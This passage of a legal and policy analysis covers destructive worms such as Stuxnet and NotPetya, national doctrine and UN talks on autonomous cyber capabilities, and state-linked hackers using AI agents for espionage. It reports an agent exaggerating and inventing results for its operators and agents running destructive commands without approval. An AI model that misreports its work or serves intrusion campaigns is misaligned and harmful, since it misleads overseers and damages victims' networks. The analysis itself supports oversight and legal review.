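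Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014 when NotPetya struck, and Biller told CyberScoop there was "no doubt" that the law of war applied between them. He and Schmitt wrote before governments had publicly blamed Russia for the attack, so they made their analysis conditional on Russian responsibility.

Schmitt and Biller argued that if NotPetya counted as an attack, it would break the bans on attacking civilian objects and on using indiscriminate weapons. Armies sometimes use airports and power companies, but Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence that disrupting the ones NotPetya hit gave Russia a military advantage. Banks, media organisations and civilian hospitals are rarely lawful targets. On this reasoning, they concluded that the operation amounted to a war crime.

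Lawyers could disagree about whether NotPetya was an attack in the legal sense because, as with the Viasat attack, the answer depends on which view of lost function they take. France would probably call it an attack, since owners had to rebuild their systems before they could use them again, while Israel probably would not. The French view makes more sense here, because a company with thousands of computers that cannot start has lost much the same thing as one whose computers have burned.

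Kaminska and colleagues, by contrast, argue that NotPetya fell below the threshold for the law of war to apply, though they accept that Russia launched it in the context of the conflict. They add that most of the damage was outside Ukraine. This does not necessarily contradict Minárik's figure of 80 percent, because that figure counts affected systems and the foreign companies may have lost more money.

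Schmitt and Biller's approach is more convincing for the release in Ukraine. Once a war exists, the law of war applies to an operation connected with the fighting, even if the operation is not a separate use of force. A destructive operation by one side's military intelligence service against the other side's economy is obviously connected with the fighting, even if the harm later spread to countries outside the war.

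### What governments did

Iran made no formal legal claim against another state over Stuxnet. A claim would have required Iran to name the state responsible and produce evidence, and it might have had to reveal how badly the plant was damaged. The Tallinn experts noted in 2012 that the international community had not clearly and publicly called any cyber incident an armed attack.

Governments reacted more openly to NotPetya than to Stuxnet. Ukraine had already blamed Russia when Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia also blamed Russia, while Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support. Russia denied responsibility.

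Several of these statements used the language of the law of war without claiming that Russia had broken it. Britain condemned the worm's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, went further in unofficial remarks, saying that malware spreading without limits "violates every standard and expectation of proportionality and discrimination".

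Kaminska and colleagues found that no state had formally said that NotPetya violated international law. Estonia and later the EU mentioned international law in their statements, but the EU referred to the law's general application in cyberspace. Governments may have avoided a precise accusation because it would also have limited what their own agencies could do.

The US and EU responded to NotPetya with measures that did not depend on showing that the attack broke international law. The US Treasury imposed sanctions in March 2018, and in July 2020 the EU sanctioned the GRU unit behind the attack, known as Unit 74455 or Sandworm. Sanctions of this kind usually count as retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful response.

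In October 2020, a federal grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted six GRU officers over NotPetya and other operations. The indictment applies American criminal law to individuals, so it does not establish whether Russia violated Ukraine's sovereignty or the law of war. The officers are unlikely to stand trial while they stay in Russia.

The response showed that most Western governments thought Russia was responsible, but it did little to settle which rule Russia had broken. A state planning a similar worm would learn that it risked sanctions and public blame, but not how much damage those governments considered unlawful.

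### The war exclusion in insurance

Courts had to consider whether NotPetya was an act of war because insurers refused to pay two victims' claims. Merck and Mondelez both held "all risk" property policies, which cover any cause of loss that the contract does not exclude. Their insurers cited a common exclusion for "warlike action" by a "government or sovereign power".

Governments had publicly blamed NotPetya on the armed forces of a state at war with Ukraine, which seemed to help the insurers. But those governments had not described it as a warlike action, and Merck was a drug company far from the fighting.

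Merck won in a New Jersey court in 2021, when the judge held that the exclusion applied only to traditional forms of warfare. The insurers appealed, and one compared NotPetya to a "cyber nuclear attack" whose collateral damage reached people far from the target. The appeals court also ruled for Merck in May 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could decide the case. Mondelez had settled with its insurer in 2022 on undisclosed terms.

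The Merck ruling does not contradict Schmitt and Biller. The judge was interpreting an insurance contract, and courts generally read an exclusion narrowly if the insurer could have worded it more clearly. Whether the law of war restricted the GRU depends on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Russia could have committed a war crime in Ukraine even though the damage to Merck did not fall under the policy's exclusion.

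### Whether the built-in limits made the difference

A lesson often drawn from the two cases is that worms can be acceptable if their designers limit what the worms do. In a careful version of this argument, Kaminska and colleagues say that the ability to spread does not by itself show that an attacker was careless. They say the problem arises when a program spreads and cannot distinguish its target from other systems before it releases its payload.

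Stuxnet spread beyond its developers' control, but they still controlled where it did damage. Biller's statement about self-replicating malware, "You have no control," is therefore too broad.

But limiting their spread did not protect bystanders in either case. NotPetya also moved only through internal and connected private networks instead of searching the internet for victims. Minárik thinks its developers probably did this to make it more targeted. They either misjudged how closely companies had linked their networks or did not care. Stuxnet's developers made a similar mistake with the contractors' networks. The important difference was the check Stuxnet ran before it damaged anything.

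If NotPetya had made such a check and destroyed data only on Ukrainian military computers, it would still have reached Maersk, but the company could have kept loading ships while its technicians removed the worm. Without its check, Stuxnet might have interfered with machinery in other factories that used the same controllers.

Self-propagation still affected the scale of the harm. A wiper installed by hand at selected Ukrainian companies would probably not have stopped work at a port in Mumbai, even if the GRU had used the same destructive code. A missing safeguard is more dangerous in a worm because the same mistake repeats on every machine it infects.

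The objection that Stuxnet also escaped its target has some merit. Symantec described the infections outside the targeted organisations as "collateral damage", although the Tallinn experts would not use that term for copies that caused no serious harm. Every owner of an infected computer still had to find and remove the worm, and could not know at first that it was harmless to them. Under the African Union's view, the worm's entry would also violate the sovereignty of each country it reached.

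The attackers also accepted some of this risk. They replaced a version that spread only in project files with versions that spread more widely. Kaminska and colleagues say the attackers probably could have deleted the worm from computers that were not targets but chose not to. The computers that programmed the controllers had no internet connection, and Symantec suggests the attackers may have thought they needed a worm that could reach those computers through many other machines.

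That explains the choice but does not remove the risk to other people. The payload check depended on detailed intelligence about Natanz, which the agent had gathered on earlier visits. Few attackers will know a target that well, and one who is wrong about what makes it distinctive could damage a similar plant elsewhere. Stuxnet's record shows that its check worked on the systems it reached, but it is weaker evidence of how a check would perform against a more common kind of target.

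Limits in one program also do not restrict what other people do with its parts. NotPetya used an exploit from the US National Security Agency, which had intended to keep it for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April 2017, and both WannaCry and NotPetya used it within three months. Any care the agency took in designing its own operations could not protect people from programs that others built with the stolen code.

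The table also shows that the limits help little with some of the legal questions. The Tallinn experts unanimously found that Stuxnet, which was carefully limited, was a use of force, whereas most lawyers think the indiscriminate NotPetya was not. Stuxnet's precision mattered under the law of war, but the main question under the UN Charter was what the worm did to the centrifuges. A precise operation can still be an unlawful use of force.

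Kaminska and colleagues propose a voluntary norm for peacetime operations. States would review each program before release and design it not to cause indiscriminate damage. Investigators could later examine the code, as they did with Stuxnet and NotPetya, to see whether the developers had complied. NotPetya would have violated this norm, which avoids the dispute over whether ruined data is physical damage.

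The norm would leave one serious gap because it covers whether a program can tell its target from other systems, but not whether the target is lawful. A worm that searched for one hospital's computers and wiped only those would satisfy it. States would need a separate rule on what they may target, such as the existing UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

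## What national doctrines say about autonomous cyber operations

A government can restrict its own hackers through internal rules without waiting for other states to agree on a norm. Most of these rules are secret, but several governments have published principles or parts of their military doctrine, the official guidance on how their forces should fight. The Australian Army Research Centre found in 2024 that states generally had no specific public policy on autonomous cyber capabilities. The US Defense Department's detailed public policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

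### What the Pentagon requires of physical weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention". A weapon that follows fixed rules can meet this definition, so the Department of Defense uses "autonomous" more broadly than people who reserve the word for software that plans its own steps.

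Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. A weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it.

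Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials must repeat the review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets or mission take it outside what they approved. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden barrage of missiles.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can satisfy it by exercising judgement before launch. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. A more recent Pentagon statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, nevertheless cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which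 suggests more human control than the directive requires.

### Why cyber capabilities are excluded

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) similarly excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations".

The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so the kind of harm malware does is not what explains why malware is excluded. The directive would apply to an autonomous weapon that disabled a drone's electronics with microwaves, but not to a program that disabled the same drone by corrupting its software.

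The Pentagon did not give a reason in the directive for excluding cyber operations. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) interpreted the exclusion as a sign that the military wanted to respond quickly to computer threats. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version, attributed the exclusion to bureaucracy in his book *Army of None* (2018). He wrote that a new policy on autonomy was already hard to get approved, and that adding cyber operations would have brought in so many more offices and issues that the effort would probably have failed.

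Scharre's account is better evidence because he took part in the decision. It suggests that the drafters postponed dealing with autonomous malware rather than judging it safe or unimportant. It does not explain why the Pentagon kept the exclusion in 2023.

The directive's exclusion removes one set of requirements but does not authorise anything, and the law of war and the Pentagon's legal reviews of weapons still apply. Nextgov therefore went too far in concluding that the Pentagon was permitting less human control over malware. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA even when the agency uses armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

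#### Stuxnet under the directive

Some of the requirements for physical weapons would apply easily to malware. Stuxnet, for example, had an end date and checked for particular machinery before doing any damage. Its designers could have cited both features to show that it would stay within the limits its commander intended.

They would have found it harder to meet the requirement about geographic area, because the worm damaged one plant but spread far beyond it. The Pentagon would have to decide whether an "engagement" includes only the damage or also the entry into each computer.

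Deactivation would be harder still, because malware may run where its operator cannot reach it. Stuxnet, for example, was built to reach computers with no internet connection, where an operator could not send it a command to stop. A strict rule that operators must always be able to intervene would therefore prohibit some of the most carefully targeted malware. A workable rule for such programs would have to accept built-in limits, such as an expiry date, and require evidence that those limits work.

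### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and review it every year. No revised version was public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly available version.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if it shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement.

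The memorandum may matter more for cyber operations than the directive. It requires any AI adopted by national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military and has no exception for cyber operations.

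An AI agent that the military or the CIA used for hacking would therefore have to be controllable. The memorandum would not cover a worm that followed fixed rules, because such a worm contains no AI. The memorandum leaves the details to later guidance, including a classified annex, so the public cannot tell how much monitoring a hacking agent must have.

#### A narrower exclusion in Congress

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed writing the directive's review process into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would exempt autonomous cyber capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". Malware designed to crash aircraft would then need the same kind of review as an autonomous missile, and its operators would need a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the malware down.

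This would close the most alarming part of the gap, but lethality is a poor measure of a worm's danger. NotPetya's designers had no reported intention to kill, so they could have argued that it was exempt. The bill also does not specify who makes the judgement or whether they must consider indirect deaths. That matters because a worm's designer may not know whether it will reach a hospital.

| US text | Status | Worm with fixed rules | AI agent used for hacking |
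|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest public version; update ordered | Excluded | Excluded |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | Not covered, if it contains no AI | Covered |
| Coons–Reed bill (2026) | Not enacted | Covered if it is a weapon that could be lethal | Covered if it could be lethal |

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's text would also require systems to keep records of how they select targets, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not settled the matter in late October, when the Center for American Progress urged it to include robust safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense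 Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### How the United States approves cyber operations

Separate and mostly classified rules determine who can approve an American offensive operation. A 2012 presidential directive that Edward Snowden leaked required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 Trump replaced it with another classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allows the president to delegate more of these decisions to the defense secretary. Officials said the aim was to let the military act faster.

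Federal law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. A medium or high estimate of collateral effects is one factor that can make an operation sensitive. The secretary must also report to the committees on legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. These duties depend on expected harm and on how the military intends to use a program. Neither duty requires Congress to approve the operation.

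In March 2026 the White House published a national cyber strategy that promised to use both offensive and defensive operations against adversaries, and to rapidly adopt AI agents to defend networks and disrupt attackers. The strategy is a short statement of priorities without detailed instructions for operators. Its plan to adopt AI agents makes the question of human approval more pressing, because an agent that has to wait for a person at each step loses much of its speed advantage.

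### Britain, France and Australia

Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, published its operating principles in April 2023. It promised that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability means legal authority, oversight by ministers and scrutiny by parliament. Precision concerns the choice and timing of targets, and calibration means assessing an operation's likely impact, including the risk of escalation.

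These principles do not depend on the type of program, so they should apply to a worm or an AI agent as much as to a person at a keyboard. A worm like NotPetya would be hard to reconcile with them. A worm like Stuxnet is harder to judge because its damage was precise even though its spread was not, and the principles are too general to settle the question. The Force keeps most details of its operations secret, so outsiders have little chance to check how it applies the principles.

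France has come closer to a rule about malware that spreads. In January 2019 it published part of its doctrine on offensive cyber operations, which the armed forces carry out under the authority of the president and the chief of the defence staff. The doctrine requires commanders to manage the risks created by the close connections between military and civilian networks.

The French defence ministry went further in its statement on international law later that year. It said that using malware in armed conflict is unlawful if the malware deliberately copies itself, cannot be controlled or reversed, and is therefore likely to do significant damage to essential civilian systems. NotPetya fits this description, but Stuxnet probably does not, because its copies did no significant damage to civilian systems. France thus treats self-copying as a warning sign but condemns it only when combined with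 a lack of control and likely serious harm.

Suppose the French, British and American cyber forces each wanted to release Mender, the worm that repairs strangers' routers, in enemy territory during a war. French lawyers would concentrate on whether anyone could stop it and how many civilian networks its failed patches might disable. British planners would have to show that the worm was precisely targeted, which is hard for a program that enters any router with a particular flaw. American officials would need legal advice and approval for the operation, but not the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

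Australia has invested openly in the technology. The Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, plans to deliver "AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" under its REDSPICE programme. Defence scientists have promoted autonomous cyber operations as a way to adapt defences "at machine speed and scale".

The Australian Army Research Centre's paper gives the most direct public advice on using such software, but it represents its author's views, not government policy. It treats offensive operations as easier to keep lawful than automatic counterattacks because planners can generally foresee the effects of an offensive operation. The paper recommends safeguards against unintended effects and unnecessary proliferation. The concern about proliferation is particular to software because a program, unlike a drone, can run on many machines at once or copy itself.

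Australia's military guidance on AI is still developing. Formal doctrine does not yet provide unit-level procedures for AI targeting, but The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers drafts. It also identifies three different policy standards for human control among Australia's coalition partners. These differences could cause trouble in a joint cyber operation if one ally expects a person to supervise the software and another accepts a commander's decision to release it as sufficient.

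### China and Russia

China has addressed autonomous weapons and cyber conflict in separate statements. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to act in ways people did not expect. An uncontrollable worm could have several of these features, but most worms would not meet the requirement that the weapon be lethal.

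China created a separate Cyberspace Force within its military in April 2024. Its defence ministry described the force's purpose in defensive terms, as protecting the country's network borders and detecting and countering intrusions.

In 2011 Russia's defence ministry published its views on military activity in "information space". It listed respect for international law among its principles and emphasised preventing and resolving conflicts. In the UN weapons talks, Russia has accepted that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to decide how. It considers existing law sufficient.

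Public principles of this kind are weak evidence of what operators may actually do. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya six years after Russia's defence ministry published its views. Western governments' principles are also weak evidence, although parliaments and courts can sometimes check what those governments claim.

### Two sets of UN talks

Governments could have dealt with autonomous cyber capabilities in either of two diplomatic forums. Since 2014, they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. A formal group of government experts has met on the subject since 2017. The cyber talks are a separate process, which began in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in the late 1990s.

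Diplomats in the autonomous weapons talks and the cyber talks have largely ignored each other's subject, partly because of how the talks began. The weapons talks grew out of fears that machines would decide to kill people, and their mandate refers to *lethal* autonomous weapons, while most malware does not kill anyone. In the cyber talks, states first had to agree that international law applied to computers at all, and they still disagree about what many of its rules require.

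Political interests probably reinforced the split. The International Human Rights Clinic lists the United States, Britain, Australia, China and Russia among the countries that have resisted negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Adding malware would make agreement harder, because governments would have to discuss capabilities they keep secret. Both processes work by consensus, so any participant can block a wider agenda. Scharre's explanation for the American exclusion applies here too, since negotiators struggling with one difficult subject have little reason to add another.

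The weapons talks have made progress on a text but have not produced a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The experts' mandate was to develop elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It left open whether the instrument would be binding.

In the July 2025 final report of the UN working group on cyber security, states recognised that AI could create new dangers but agreed on no rules for autonomous cyber operations. The group's successor, the Global Mechanism, has thematic groups that could take up the subject. It is probably a better forum than the weapons talks for malware that spreads or acts by itself, because most such malware operates in peacetime and does not kill. The weapons talks would be more suitable for malware designed to cause deaths.

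### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched another effort, the Pall Mall Process, in London in February 2024. It concerns the market for commercial intrusion tools, including spyware and hacking services, and involves companies and civil society groups as well as governments. At a conference in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Ghana, backed a voluntary code of practice for states. The United States said later that month that it planned to join. China, Russia and Israel, which is home to several leading spyware companies, were not among the original supporters.

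Under the code, governments should license exports of intrusion tools, check the suppliers their agencies buy from, and make sure that police and intelligence services use the tools lawfully and under independent oversight. They should also support victims and avoid obstructing legitimate security research.

The process rests on four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Precision means developing and using tools in ways that avoid or reduce unintended consequences. A government that follows the code should therefore hesitate to buy a self-spreading program if the vendor cannot show where it will stop spreading. The same reasoning applies to a commercial AI agent that chooses its own way into a network.

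The code has no penalties for governments that ignore it, and it does not cover tools that a state's own programmers build, so it would not have applied to Stuxnet or NotPetya. But even without a treaty, governments that buy intrusion tools have some influence over the market, because they can refuse to buy from companies that do not test their products or that sell to abusive customers.

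## AI agents under the law between states

Hackers linked to governments already use AI agents, mainly to steal information. These cases show how the peacetime rules apply when software carries out most of an operation. They provide little evidence about wartime attacks, so lawyers have to test the laws of war against hypothetical operations.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of them.

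Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours before and after a break-in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The agent often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check what it reported.

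Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as the company suggested. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but did not publish the calculation. It also left out technical evidence, such as the hackers' internet addresses, that other investigators could have used to check its account or the attribution to China.

These criticisms are fair, but the exact percentage matters little legally. Even by Anthropic's account, people selected each organisation and authorised each break-in, and the agent chose what to do within the limits they set.

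### Cases of 2026

In July 2026 hackers ran up to eight AI agents at once against Taiwan's government. Over four days they broke into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware (2026). They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry said the affected agencies had handled the incident successfully (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026).

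Some experts called the attack on Taiwan the first fully autonomous attack on a government. The ministry instead described it as a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but neither the ministry nor Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, would confirm where it came from.

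Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company had stopped since the previous December. One case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic observed that people were often supervising attacks instead of carrying them out, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

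The most widely used tool of the year was ARTEX, a penetration-testing program that a Chinese security engineer released as open source in July. It directs a team of agents and works with any AI model. Microsoft said a group aligned with the Chinese government used it to breach government, defence, energy and other organisations (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Most of the group's attempts failed, but several times it gained privileged access in under three hours.

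By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had used the program. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that they included state-backed hackers from China and North Korea. By then, the engineer had withdrawn ARTEX and denied responsibility for its misuse, but copies were circulating and at least one Chinese company was selling a version.

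US officials also suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against FBI and Agriculture Department systems, according to a New York Times report that Pavithran (2026) summarises in *US agency breaches raise alarm*. China denies involvement, and the FBI did not name a state in its public alert about ARTEX.

Hackers probably based in Kazakhstan used an AI agent to help them spy on neighbouring governments, and they stole thousands of documents sent to or handled by Tajikistan's defence ministry. They had set up the agent to run some potentially destructive commands without asking, according to *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026). Researchers have not established a link to the Kazakh government.

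In November, Google described an operation by Russian-speaking hackers as the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Experts had said much the same about the attack on Taiwan three months earlier. There is no agreed definition of "fully autonomous", so a lawyer learns more from asking who picked the targets, which steps needed approval and what the agent could do without it than from the label.

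The peacetime rules treat these thefts the same way whether a person or an agent copied the files. If a state was responsible, the African Union would find a violation of sovereignty, but Britain would not. Victim states may also have reasons not to call spying illegal, such as their own spying. President Trump said "We spy on China, they spy on us" when asked about Chinese espionage.

### Reviewing a weapon that plans its own steps

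Suppose State A is at war with State B and wants to delay the trains that carry enemy troops. It gives an agent that goal and access to hacking tools. The agent has to find its own way into the railway's network and work out which computers to disable.

State A must check that a new weapon is lawful before using it. If the agent only maps the network, it is usually not considered a weapon, so State A might skip the review. But the same agent could wreck the network an hour later if its permissions allow it. State A should therefore decide whether to review the agent based on what it is able and allowed to do, not on its first task.

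Reviewers will find an AI agent harder to assess than Stuxnet, which followed fixed rules written for known equipment. In a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Samuli Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" whose developers give it only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges' computers. It would test different strategies and could behave in ways its developers did not expect. Investigators could learn exactly what Stuxnet did by analyzing its code, but they might not be able to explain why the AI version acted as it did.

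The behavior of State A's agent depends on its model, instructions and tools, and on the network it enters. Testers can hold the first three constant, but they can test the agent only on networks they have built. The results can show how often the agent stayed within its limits on those networks, but they cannot prove that it will do so on State B's railway network.

Lawyers who think existing law is sufficient can point out that weapons reviewers have never needed certainty. Reviewers assess a weapon's expected use, and they approve artillery shells that sometimes miss. If State A cannot show that it can limit the agent's effects, the reviewers should reject the agent.

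The opposing argument is that artillery shells miss in a known pattern and land fairly near the target. An agent might make a kind of mistake nobody tested for, with effects in another country. Several copies could also make the same mistake at once. Approving the agent in general, before anyone knows which network it will enter, would then mean very little.

The legal standard seems adequate, but the usual review procedure does not. Reviewers can be more confident about controls outside the model than about the model's judgement. For example, a separate program could block every connection the agent attempts to an address not on an approved list. The reviewers could test that program thoroughly and approve the agent only for use with it.

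They also need to decide in advance which changes require another review. Article 36 does not specify this, but State A could reasonably adopt rules like these:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Repeat the tests, then have lawyers review the results |
| Operators let the agent delete data without approval | New review |
| Operators give it a different kind of target | New review |
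| The agent enters a type of network that nobody tested | New tests, and a new review if the results differ |
| Operators replace one approved address with another on the same military network | No new review, but the normal checks before an attack |

A model update belongs on the list even if the supplier calls it minor. A programmer can compare two versions of a worm line by line, but comparing two models' weights does not reveal how their behaviour differs. If State A uses a hosted model, the supplier may be able to change it between the review and the attack. State A could avoid this by running a fixed version on its own computers.

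### Distinguishing targets and weighing civilian harm

Once inside the railway's network, the agent has to tell military systems from civilian ones. It may do this well if the difference is technical. For example, troop trains might run on a separate scheduling system with a recognisable name and format, and the agent could check for these before acting.

The task is harder if one server schedules troop trains, commuter trains and deliveries of hospital supplies. The server may be a lawful target because of its military use. State A must then compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage.

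An agent could help with the first half of that comparison by counting the passenger trains and hospital deliveries that depend on the server. The second half depends on the commander's plans, because delaying a brigade by one day might decide a battle or achieve nothing. Someone would have to give the agent that information, and even then there is no formula for how many cancelled hospital deliveries a day's delay would justify.

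Additional Protocol I places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". People who consider existing law sufficient read this as a complete answer, because the commander must weigh the harm before releasing the agent and must not release it if its likely effects are too uncertain. Haataja similarly concludes that the people who decide to use such software must ensure its use is lawful.

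Their opponents object that the commander's judgement can go out of date. The troops might leave by road, or the hospital might start relying on the railway after another route closes. Commanders must cancel an attack if they learn that the civilian harm would be excessive, but they may never learn this if nobody is watching. The commander may also have approved only a general goal, without considering the particular server the agent disables.

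Requiring a person to approve each strike would help only if that person has reliable information. The hackers of 2025 approved break-ins after spending a few minutes reviewing an agent's findings, which were sometimes fabricated. A commander could meet a similar approval requirement by accepting an agent's report that a server is military. Before approving a destructive step, the commander should have evidence from a source other than the agent.

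For now, a person has to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage and turn the result into limits the agent can follow. State A could restrict the agent to a list of systems that people have checked, and rule out any action that would stop the hospital's deliveries. It could also set an expiry time based on the troop movements, because the military advantage disappears once the brigade has arrived. The agent would still choose its route and timing within these limits, but would not decide how much civilian harm was acceptable.

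A geographic limit is useful but less precise, because an internet address does not always reveal where a computer is. State B's railway might also keep its schedules in a data centre abroad. State A should instruct the agent to stop if the agent cannot tell where a system is. The agent should also stop by itself if it loses contact with its operators, since a recall order would not reach it.

### Automatic hack-back

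A hack-back is a counterattack on the computers behind an intrusion. Haataja analyses automatic hack-backs using the example of Chaos, a fictional AI program that protects State A's government networks. It blocks hostile traffic, traces the source and can disrupt computers in another country without waiting for a person.

Blocking raises few legal problems because it happens on State A's own systems. Haataja thinks few states would object to tracing that only collects intelligence, but that may be too optimistic, since the African Union regards even that kind of intrusion as unlawful. If Chaos disrupts computers in State B, State A probably needs a legal justification.

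To act in self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that State B was responsible, both technically and legally. It would also need to judge whether the harm amounted to an armed attack, whether blocking or diplomacy could stop it, and how much force was proportionate. Haataja argues that State A could write some technical thresholds into the program, but that other parts of the decision are political and "not amenable to coding".

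He is even more sceptical about anticipatory self-defence. If Chaos found State B's malware in a power grid before the malware had done any harm, Chaos would have to assess State B's intentions and the relations between the two governments. It could often remove the danger by deleting the malware, which would make force unnecessary.

Haataja does not consider whether Chaos's response could be lawful as a countermeasure, which would not require an armed attack. Chaos would still have to attribute the operation to State B, establish that State B had breached international law and meet the other conditions for countermeasures. Whether a simple intrusion is a breach depends on State A's view of sovereignty, so its lawyers would have to settle that view before programmers could write the rule.

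The cases of 2026 show how hard attribution can be, even with weeks to investigate. Taiwan's ministry would not confirm the origin of an attack from the month before. Criminals and state hackers from two countries all use ARTEX, so finding the program on a network does not identify the attacker. An attacker's skill is also becoming weaker evidence. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's September findings as saying that AI had removed the advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals.

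Supporters of automatic responses can argue that the law is too slow for such attacks. In the attack Microsoft investigated, the hackers made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which left human defenders no time to respond. A government that must first identify the attacker, give notice and offer to talk may lose its data before it finishes.

But that attack also shows that automatic defences can block sign-ins without entering anyone else's computers. Nearly 98 percent of the sign-in activity ran into an account lockout, according to Greig. State A does not need to know who is attacking to lock an account. The hackers still got into many organisations, so blocking is not enough by itself, but when it fails, State A is no closer to knowing whom to attack in return.

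Supporters of the existing law have the better case here. The conditions for countermeasures protect bystanders, including the owners of hijacked servers, so an automatic system that cannot meet those conditions should not counterattack. Faster attacks make mistakes more likely, and two automatic systems could escalate a conflict before either government noticed.

One limited form might be lawful. Suppose people in State A have traced a continuing campaign to particular State B government servers, judged it unlawful and called on State B to stop. They could then authorise Chaos to temporarily disconnect only those servers each time the attack resumes. The authorisation would expire within days, and an officer could suspend it at any time. People would already have chosen the targets and the reason for acting, so Chaos would decide only when to act.

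### When a state answers for its agent

An army or intelligence agency that deploys an agent is responsible for it much as it would be for a missile. The agent has no separate legal personality that could relieve the state of responsibility for the damage. Haataja applies this to his AI Stuxnet, arguing that if it behaves unpredictably and causes destruction in a country its developers never meant to affect, the state that designed and activated it has used force against that country.

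He relies on the International Law Commission (ILC), which says that unless a rule requires a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters". The ban on force has no such requirement. The Tallinn experts took the same view of the rule on sovereignty.

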